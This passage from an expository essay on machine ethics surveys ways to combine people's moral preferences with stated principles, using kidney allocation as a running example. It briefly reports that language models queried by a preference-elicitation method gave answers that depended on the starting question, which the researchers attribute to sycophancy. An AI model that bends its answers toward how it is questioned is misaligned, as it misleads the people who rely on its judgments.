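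### Overturning a unanimous view

If everyone prefers A to B, any method of combining their weights should at least rank A above B. Economists call this the *weak Pareto principle*. Averaging satisfies it as long as each person's share of the average is the same for both options. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2026) shows that averaging can violate the principle when the shares depend on the context.

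One proposal is to combine moral theories, weighting each by how many people support it, and to adjust the weights to the situation. A theory that judges actions by their consequences, for example, would get less weight when the consequences are hard to predict. The proposal adjusts the weights separately for each action, because predictions may be more reliable for one action than for another.

In their example, a firefighting robot in a burning hospital can save either a supply of scarce insulin or an unconscious patient. An act utilitarian judges each action by its consequences, while a two-level utilitarian normally follows rules and calculates consequences only when the rules fall short.

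| Theory | Weight for insulin | Score for insulin | Weight for patient | Score for patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.60 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.40 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Weighted total | | 2.20 | | 2.61 |

Both theories favour the insulin, but the robot saves the patient. If it had ignored the context and used weights of 0.6 and 0.4 for both actions, the insulin would have scored higher, by 2.2 to 1.2. Szabo and Modgil compare the reversal to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found within groups disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. For example, the University of California, Berkeley, once admitted a smaller share of women than men overall, even though women did about as well as men or better in most departments. This happened because women were more likely to apply to the departments that were hardest to get into. Szabo and Modgil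 think that the reversal is not necessarily a fault and that it shows the limits of methods that ignore context.

The example is less convincing for weights learned from choices. The patient wins only because two-level utilitarianism gives higher scores to both actions and has more weight when the robot evaluates the patient. Subtracting 3 from both of that theory's scores would leave its preference just as strong, but the insulin would then win 1 to 0. Pairwise choices reveal only differences between scores, so we can't use them to determine which version is correct. A designer who wants to adjust for context can avoid the problem by using the same adjusted weights for every option in a case. For instance, if predictions of life-years are unreliable for one of two patients, people who care mainly about life-years should have less influence on the whole comparison.

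### Asking people how to combine

The method of combination is itself a moral choice, so researchers could elicit that too. Becquey, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Via Power-Mean Elicitation*, do this for a family of rules that measure the total harm of an outcome as

harm = (sum over groups of weight × loss^*p*)^(1/*p*)

The weights add up to 1 and are known in advance, for example from the size of each group. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the average loss, which a utilitarian would minimise. As *p* grows, large losses count for more, until only the worst-off group matters.

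Suppose three equal groups lose 0, 0 and 6 points under one policy and 3 points each under another. The first has the lower average loss, but the second is better for the worst-off group. The two policies are equally bad when *p* is about 1.6, so someone who chooses the second must have a higher *p*. Further questions can narrow the range, much like the binary search for the value of a dependent.

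Becquey and colleagues tested the method only on language models, all now old, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 4. It needed about ten questions on average, but the resulting rule depended on where the search began. In a disaster-relief scenario, starting at *p* = 1 led every model to a nearly utilitarian rule, while starting at the other extreme led to more egalitarian ones. They suggest that sycophancy caused this and that mixing in random dilemmas might help. People may be just as easy to steer, since question order also affects their moral judgments.

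Even if the method works on people, they will probably disagree about *p*. Ana might want to minimise the average loss while Carl wants to protect the worst-off, and someone would still have to decide how to combine their answers.

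## Joining learned weights to stated principles

Even if Ana, Ben and Carl agree on how to combine their weights, they may produce a rule that a hospital shouldn't use. Suppose all three take points off for a criminal record, but the hospital's ethics code forbids counting criminal records. Someone has to decide whether the code or the survey should prevail, and what each should control when they don't conflict.

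### Top-down and bottom-up

The usual terms for this problem come from *Artificial Morality* (Allen, Smit and Wallach, 2005), which distinguishes top-down, bottom-up and hybrid ways of getting machines to behave morally. *Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021) traces the distinction to a 2000 paper by Allen and other colleagues.

In *Why Machine Ethics?* (2006), Allen, Wallach and Smit point out that an engineer might treat ethics as one more set of constraints on a program. The constraints could be specific, like a speed limit, or as abstract as "Never cause harm to a human being". They could also be hard, so the program never violates them, or soft, so it can stretch them to meet other goals. The first top-down idea that occurs to philosophers is to encode a whole ethical theory. But the principles in these theories often recommend incompatible actions or none, and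 a computer can't work through the limitless consequences of an action. Training a machine the way children learn morality might be more practical, although Allen and his colleagues note that this process is unreliable even in humans.

The best argument for stated principles is that people can inspect them in advance and that they cover cases nobody thought to put in a survey. A rule that ethnicity must never count applies to every pair of patients, even if most respondents are biased. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson add that moral reasoning is systematic. Anyone who can see that it is wrong for Jane to lie to Mary for no reason can also see that it is wrong for Mary to lie to Jane, but a system that only learns associations might not make the connection. Modern language models handle most swaps like this one, but a written rule guarantees the same judgment in both cases.

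The best argument for learning is that people often recognise the right choice without being able to state the rule behind it. Tennant and colleagues point out that nobody has managed to define "harm" for a robot that could find itself in any situation. In one of Isaac Asimov's stories, a robot endangers its human colleagues by standing still, because moving in either direction would risk breaking one of its laws. Experimenters have since reported similar deadlocks in real robots. A hospital's code has the same weakness if it requires doctors to consider both medical benefit and waiting time but gives no rule for trading one off against the other.

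Learning can also fail by picking up people's prejudices. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after it learned from Twitter users and began repeating their racist and misogynistic remarks. Learning doesn't remove the need for principles either. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) discusses several methods that might avoid specifying principles directly, including an evolutionary one that selects the simulated agents that appear to be most moral, but whoever selects the agents still needs some standard of what counts as moral.

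### What people's choices can add

A hospital can use people's choices to set the weights among principles it already accepts, such as medical benefit and waiting time. The choices can also reveal a missing consideration. Suppose a rule based on benefit and waiting time predicts most choices well but is repeatedly wrong about choices involving patients who care for a relative. These errors suggest that the hospital's principles leave out something that matters to people.

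A principle can sound right until people see what it would do, so one way to test it is to show them specific cases. Many would agree that a hospital should save as many years of life as possible, but fewer might accept that a thirty-year-old should then get priority over a sixty-year-old nearly every time.

Finally, people's choices can reveal exceptions to a rule. A hospital might give each kidney to whoever has waited longest, but find that most people would make an exception for a patient who can no longer have dialysis. The hospital can then write that exception into the rule, which is clearer than giving urgency a large weight and balancing it against waiting time in every case.

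### A training loop

A hospital could combine these uses in a repeating procedure.

1. A committee states its principles. Some determine which features the rule may use. Others set hard limits, for example that no patient receives a kidney their body would almost certainly reject.
2. Respondents compare patients, and a model fits weights to the permitted features. The principles can restrict the weights too, for instance by requiring that extra years of life never count against a patient.
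3. Researchers apply the whole rule to cases they had set aside and look for conflicts with people's judgments. They repeat these cases, so that they don't mistake a slip for a disagreement.
4. The committee examines each conflict that remains and revises either the principle or the judgment, giving its reasons.
5. The researchers refit the weights and test the new rule on fresh cases. The old ones are no longer a fair test, because the committee has already adjusted the rule to fit them.

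A hard limit differs from a large weight, which a big enough benefit can outweigh. At 0.10 points per life-year, a 3-point penalty is outweighed once a patient would gain more than 30 years. Tennant and colleagues describe a system that enforces hard limits on an agent learning by trial and error. A separate "normative supervisor" checks every possible action against a set of norms written in formal logic and passes on only those that comply. If none fully complies, the supervisor provides a relaxed set, which avoids the deadlock in Asimov's story.

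The fourth step resembles what the philosopher John Rawls called *reflective equilibrium* in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls starts from people's considered judgments, those they make calmly, confidently and with nothing to gain. He compares these with general principles that might explain them. Where the two conflict, people can give up either one, and they keep adjusting until the two fit together. Any principle or judgment can be revised, but some judgments are much firmer than others. Rawls was confident that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust, but much less sure about the correct distribution of wealth.

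Suppose the hospital's code forbids counting a patient's past drinking, but respondents keep choosing the lighter drinker. When the committee asks why, most say they expect the kidney to last longer in that patient. The committee might then narrow the principle so that the rule can't treat drinking as a fault but can use medical evidence about how long a transplant will last. Other respondents say the heavier drinker brought his kidney disease on himself. They withdraw that judgment when they learn the disease is inherited, so the committee doesn't change the principle in response to it.

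Critics of reflective equilibrium reply that a group can make its principles fit its prejudices, and that two groups can reach different equilibria. Rawls later distinguished a "wide" version, in which people also consider rival principles and the best arguments for them. This makes it harder for a prejudice to survive, but doesn't guarantee that groups will agree. Survey answers are also a poor substitute for considered judgments, since a respondent may spend only ten seconds on each. Relaxing a principle to fit the data always makes the rule look more accurate, so a committee using the loop may be tempted to do it every time, which would make the system purely bottom-up.

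### When a forbidden feature comes back

Suppose the committee keeps its ban on considering criminal records, because courts decide how to punish crimes and hospitals shouldn't add to the sentence. It already has a survey that showed respondents each patient's criminal record, employment and expected gain in life-years. The fitted weights are 0.10 per life-year, −1.0 for a record and zero for being unemployed. Half the patients in the survey have a record. To make the patients realistic, the researchers made 80 percent of those with a record unemployed, compared with 20 percent of those without one.

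The simplest way to comply is to delete the weight for criminal records. The researchers fit all three weights, then set that one to zero. Being out of work still gets no weight, as respondents wanted.

Another way is to *refit without the feature*, using the same answers but hiding the records from the model. Take the pairs in which one patient has a job, the other doesn't, and both would gain the same number of years. In 64 percent of these pairs, only the unemployed patient has a record, and respondents choose the employed patient 73 percent of the time. In 4 percent, only the employed patient has a record, and they choose that patient 27 percent of the time. In the rest, the records match and the choice is even. Overall, the employed patient wins

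0.64 × 0.731 + 0.04 × 0.269 + 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.639

of these comparisons. The model can't see why, so it gives being out of work a weight of −ln(0.639/0.361), or −0.57. That is worth almost six years of life. An unemployed patient who has never committed a crime would now lose to an employed one who would gain five years less, which is the opposite of what the respondents wanted.

The researchers could instead run a new survey that never shows the feature. Respondents could still guess each patient's record from whether the patient is employed. If they assume the same 80 and 20 percent and apply the same penalty, they will take 0.8 points off an unemployed patient and 0.2 off an employed one, a difference of 0.6.

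| Method | Weight on being out of work | Extra life-years an unemployed patient needs to draw level |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the weight after fitting | 0 | 0 |
| Refit without criminal records | −0.57 | 5.7 |
| Never show records, and respondents don't guess | 0 | 0 |
| Never show records, and respondents guess | −0.60 | 6.0 |

Deleting the weight works best here, but only because the survey contains enough employed patients with a record, and unemployed patients without one, to separate the effect of a record from the effect of employment. Deletion also assumes that each feature's effect doesn't depend on the others. If respondents cared less about the dependents of patients with a record, the fitted weight on dependents would be too low, and deleting the weight on records wouldn't correct it.

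Better survey design prevents most of the problem. If the researchers draw employment and criminal records independently, refitting leaves the weight on employment at zero. If they don't want to vary criminal records, they can tell respondents that none of the patients has one, so respondents don't have to guess. If they have already collected answers, they can fit the model with and without the forbidden feature. If another feature's weight changes a lot when the forbidden one is removed, that feature is probably a proxy for it. This comparison requires the hospital to let auditors see criminal records, even though the rule must never use them.

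The committee also has to decide what its principle means, which no survey method can settle. If people who have been in prison are in worse health, they may gain fewer years from a transplant and rank lower even under a rule that ignores their records. This is acceptable if the principle only forbids counting records, but not if it requires that people with a record do as well as everyone else.

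### Learning principles from experts' verdicts

GenEth, a system by Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, learns principles instead of weights. *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics* (Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit, 2024) explains how it works. Experts in a field choose the ethically relevant features and decide which action is right in a set of dilemmas. Each action gets a whole number for each feature, usually from −2 (strongly violates it) to 2 (strongly promotes it). The program then uses *inductive logic programming*, a method for finding logical rules that fit examples, to find roughly the most general principle that agrees with all the experts' verdicts.

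For example, suppose the features are preventing harm to a patient and respecting the patient's autonomy. Action A scores 1 on harm prevention and −1 on autonomy, while B scores −1 and 2. The experts choose B, which is 2 points worse on harm prevention and 3 points better on autonomy. In another case, they reject an action that is also 3 points better on autonomy because it is 4 points worse on harm prevention. A principle that fits both verdicts is "prefer an action that is at least 3 points better on autonomy, unless it is 4 points worse on harm prevention". Fitting a model with additive weights to the same verdicts would show that a point of autonomy is worth between two-thirds and four-thirds of a point of harm prevention. The principle is easier for a doctor to read and challenge, but it doesn't apply when the autonomy advantage is only 2 points.

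GenEth can't learn from contradictory verdicts, so someone has to remove the inconsistencies first. That would be a serious drawback with ordinary survey respondents, who often contradict themselves. Asking experts may not avoid the problem. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson cite research in which irrelevant factors swayed professional ethicists' judgments as much as other people's.

### Estimating the weights of reasons

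Alcaraz and colleagues keep numerical weights but give them a richer structure. Their model represents a moral choice as a set of reasons for and against each option, and other facts can strengthen, weaken or cancel a reason. The model can therefore represent the kind of case that holists about reasons use to argue against fixed weights.

In their example, you have a piece of cake and can eat it or give it to your niece. You promised your mother that you would eat it (a reason of weight 2), and you would enjoy it (2). Your niece is hungry (3) and would enjoy it too (2), but she stole a toy today, which is a reason not to reward her (3). Eating the cake scores 2 + 2 = 4 and giving it away scores 3 + 2 − 3 = 2, so you should eat it.

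Then your mother releases you from the promise, which cancels that reason. You also know that your niece regrets the theft, which weakens the reason against her by 2. The score for eating the cake is now 2 and the score for giving it away is 3 + 2 − 1 = 4, so you should give it to your niece.

People have to supply this structure, but a program can estimate the weights from cases with known verdicts. It uses a *genetic algorithm*, which imitates natural selection. The program keeps ten candidate sets of weights and counts how many of the known verdicts each set matches. It keeps the best candidates, swaps parts between some of them, and makes random changes to introduce new values. It repeats this process for up to 100 generations.

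Alcaraz and colleagues tested the method only on artificial data. They generated random networks of reasons with known weights, calculated the right answer in 500 cases with five options each, trained the program on 200 cases and tested it on the other 300. With 50 considerations, it was right about 90 percent of the time or more, depending on the formula it used to combine them. With 100, accuracy was well above 80 percent.

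The program also seemed tolerant of errors. When the researchers replaced 40 percent of the training verdicts with random ones, accuracy stayed between 90 and 95 percent. They suspected that much of this accuracy came from the program's structure, which specifies which facts are reasons for what, so they tested it with equal weights and no training. Accuracy was still 62 to 73 percent. Learning the weights therefore added 22 to 28 percentage points, and the structure accounted for the rest. For a hospital, this suggests that a good list of considerations, including how they affect one another, may matter more than precise weights. But real networks of reasons may not resemble random ones, and random errors are easier to overcome than a bias that most respondents share.

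### Principles as rewards

Many AI agents learn by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions and repeats those that earn a high numerical reward. A designer can write a moral principle into the reward and let the agent learn how to act on it. Tennant and colleagues describe experiments that do this in simple two-player games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player chooses to cooperate or defect. Defecting earns a player more whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

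A utilitarian reward is the sum of the two players' payoffs. A reward for equality is

1 − |own payoff − other's payoff| / (own payoff + other's payoff)

which is 1 when the payoffs are equal. A reward for kindness is a fixed amount for cooperating, and a rule-based reward penalises defecting against someone who cooperated in the previous round. There is also a mixed reward,

β × equality + (1 − β) × kindness

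where β is between 0 and 1. The table assumes that cooperating earns 1 point for kindness.

| Agent / other player | Payoffs | Utilitarian | Equality | Mixed, β = 0.5 | Mixed, β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates / cooperates | 3, 3 | 6 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cooperates / defects | 1, 4 | 5 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| Defects / cooperates | 4, 1 | 5 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Defects / defects | 2, 2 | 4 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

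A utilitarian agent does best by cooperating, whatever the other player does. An agent that cares only about equality is just as satisfied when both defect as when both cooperate, so a principle that sounds attractive can reward a bad outcome. In a single round against a defector, the mixed agent earns more by cooperating if β is below 0.625 and more by defecting if β is above that.

β is a moral weight, and people's comparisons could set it. In these experiments the principles came from moral theory. Tennant and colleagues report that such rewards lead agents to behave more cooperatively, and that the same approach worked on agents based on language models, which learned a selfish strategy first and then partly unlearned it. The games have only two actions, so they show that an agent can learn from a stated principle, but not that anyone could write a formula for a kidney committee's principles.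 A follow-up, *A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment* (2025), turns to combining fixed rewards like these with reward models learned from people.

### Learning what values mean and how much they count

Two people who disagree about who should get a kidney may both value fairness but give it different weights, or they may mean different things by it. An ordinary pairwise comparison isn't enough to distinguish these cases. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) distinguish them by asking which of two behaviours is better in terms of one named value, such as safety, and which of the same two is better overall.

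The designers name the values in advance. From answers about single values, a neural network learns a score for how well any action serves each one. The method assumes that people nearly agree about this. From the overall answers, it learns how much weight people give to each value, and it sorts them into groups with similar weights. The score for a whole sequence of actions is

score for group *g* = sum over values of (group *g*'s weight × how well the sequence serves that value)

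The program also learns how to act for each group, and keeps asking new questions about candidate behaviours. Keeping the groups separate avoids the averaging problem in the example of Ana, Ben and Carl, although a hospital would still have to choose one group's rule or combine the rules.

The researchers tested this in two simulated worlds. In the first, 15 artificial firefighters with five sets of weights balanced professional practice against saving lives regardless of the consequences. In the second, 28 artificial agents with 14 sets of weights guided a car, balancing reaching the destination, keeping pedestrians safe and providing a comfortable ride.

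| Result on new comparisons | Firefighters | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with each agent's overall preferences | 97% | 91% |
| Agreement about what each value means | 95–97% | 75–89% |
| Groups found (true number of weight sets) | 4 or 5 (5) | 4 to 6 (14) |

An existing method without the special treatment of groups reached 92 percent on overall preferences for the firefighters and 89 percent for the car. The new method had a larger advantage in learning what the values mean, particularly safety, where it scored 88 percent, compared with 75 percent for the existing method. It scored lowest on comfort, at 75 percent. Even for the firefighters, fewer than half of the learned ways of acting were exactly optimal, though most were close.

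The artificial agents all added up values using fixed weights and agreed on what each value meant, so they satisfied the method's assumptions. People might agree about what makes a car ride comfortable but not about what makes a kidney allocation fair. If they disagree about fairness, the program would blend their conceptions into one that perhaps nobody holds, and the weights would apply to that blend. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also acknowledge that the method needs to work with fewer questions to be practical, and that it should allow weights to depend on context.

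### Written principles in language models

The most widely used hybrid systems today are language models. In *Constitutional AI*, a training method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, developers write a list of principles in ordinary language. As Tennant and colleagues describe it, a language model then judges which of two replies better follows one of the principles. Developers train a reward model on many such judgments, then use reinforcement learning to make the chatbot more likely to give replies that the reward model scores highly. The original principles drew on the UN's declaration of human rights, technology companies' terms of service, and the developers' own ideas. A later variant, Collective Constitutional AI, uses principles from members of the public.

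The method thus turns stated principles into preference data, the reverse of GenEth, which turns verdicts into principles. Other developers have written a "model spec", a document of rules for the model, such as protecting people's privacy. If they only put these rules in the model's instructions, they rely on the model to infer what each rule requires in a new situation.

Neither kind of document has to include moral weights. A list of principles might include being honest and avoiding harm, but not how much harm would justify withholding the truth. The trained model still resolves such conflicts, so it behaves as if it had weights, but nobody chose them or can look them up. These weights depend on which principles the developers used, how they worded them and how the judging model interpreted them. Tennant and colleagues count this as a disadvantage for safety, because people can read the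 principles but can't easily interpret what the model learned from them. They also note that the original experiment used the principles only to make a model less harmful, not more helpful.

Researchers can estimate a language model's implied weights by giving it pairs of cases, as Dickerson and colleagues did with kidney patients. A developer who disliked the result would have to rewrite the principles or retrain the model, then measure again. A weighted sum is far cruder than a language model, but a committee can change the value of a dependent from five life-years to four and know exactly what effect that will have.

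### Whether preferences can show what is right

All of these hybrids use facts about what people choose, and many philosophers object that such facts can't establish what anyone ought to do. *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) made this objection to research on aligning AI with human values, much of which, it argued, pays too little attention to what "value" means. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson develop the argument in four steps:

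- No valid argument leads from purely factual premises to a moral conclusion. If most people penalise patients with a criminal record, it doesn't follow that a hospital should.
- Adding the premise that machines ought to share our values would close the gap, but that premise is itself a moral claim and needs a defence.
- Collecting better data doesn't help, because people have biases they are unaware of and would reject if they noticed them.
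- Deciding which data are biased requires a moral standard, and learning that standard from the same data would be circular.

They direct the objection at many hybrids too. If principles only rule out certain options, the system still needs a way to choose among the rest. If it does so by learning moral norms from people, it again faces the gap between facts and values. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, an earlier version of the argument, made a similar criticism of the hybrid that Allen and his colleagues recommended, calling it useful as a teaching strategy but not genuine ethical reasoning.

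Kim, Hooker and Donaldson propose taking moral principles from philosophy, mainly the Kantian tradition, instead of learning them from data. The principles concern whether everyone could act the same way, whether an action respects people's autonomy and whether it promotes welfare. Applied to a plan, each principle produces a factual claim. The plan is ethical only if these claims are true, and data are needed only to check them.

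For example, suppose a doctor plans to exaggerate a patient's symptoms to get the patient a kidney sooner. Applying one principle means checking whether the plan would still work if every doctor with the same reason did it. If they all exaggerated, hospitals would presumably stop believing them and the plan would fail. Whether hospitals would react that way is an empirical question that a computer could help answer from past data. Doctors' opinions of exaggeration would matter only as another fact about the world.

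This works well for ruling out plans but less well for choosing weights. It is hard to see how any of the three principles could show that a dependent should count for five years of life and not four. A committee that rejects survey data would still have to pick a number, and its members' intuitions are also just facts about what some people think.

A better defence of learned weights states the missing moral premise. A hospital could hold that where several rules are morally acceptable, the people who pay for the system and depend on it should have a say in which rule it uses. The survey then works like an election, which can give a government the authority to act without proving that its policies are right. This premise is narrower than the claim that machines should share our values, since it applies only to rules that other principles already permit. It still needs support, but there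 are familiar arguments for it, such as fairness to the people who must live with the result.

Another reply is that principles also need support, and some of it comes from judgments about cases. Most people would reject a theory that implied hospitals should let patients die to save on paperwork. In reflective equilibrium, people explicitly revise principles and judgments in light of each other. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson prefer to derive obligations from first principles rather than rely on conflicting intuitions. But philosophers disagree about first principles too, and Kim, Hooker and Donaldson refer readers elsewhere for a full defence of the ones they use. Only considered judgments can support principles in this way, so survey researchers would need to give respondents time, information and a chance to reconsider.

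*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, makes a different criticism. As Li (2026) explains it in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, developers assume that preferences are concrete expressions of values, so a system that matches people's preferences will also match their values. But a preference can be superficial or fleeting, and it usually leaves out the reasons behind it. Combining many people's preferences can also miss the standards of a profession. In Li's example, nurses may focus on caring for the whole person and speaking up for patients, while doctors concentrate on diagnosis and treatment. Both follow the same ethical principles, but pooling their answers could blur what each role requires. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather have AI systems follow norms that suit a particular purpose and that the people affected could agree to.

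Kidney allocation already fits part of this description, because the rule has one purpose. But a rule can match the average weights of a thousand respondents without their having agreed to it, and it might still treat one group of patients in a way they could reasonably reject. The survey wouldn't show their reasons, so the committee would have to ask them, perhaps by showing patients the draft rule and inviting objections before adopting it. If a patient then asks why dependents count, the committee can give its argument, and if the patient asks why each one counts for five years of life, it can explain that no argument settled the exact number, so it asked the public.
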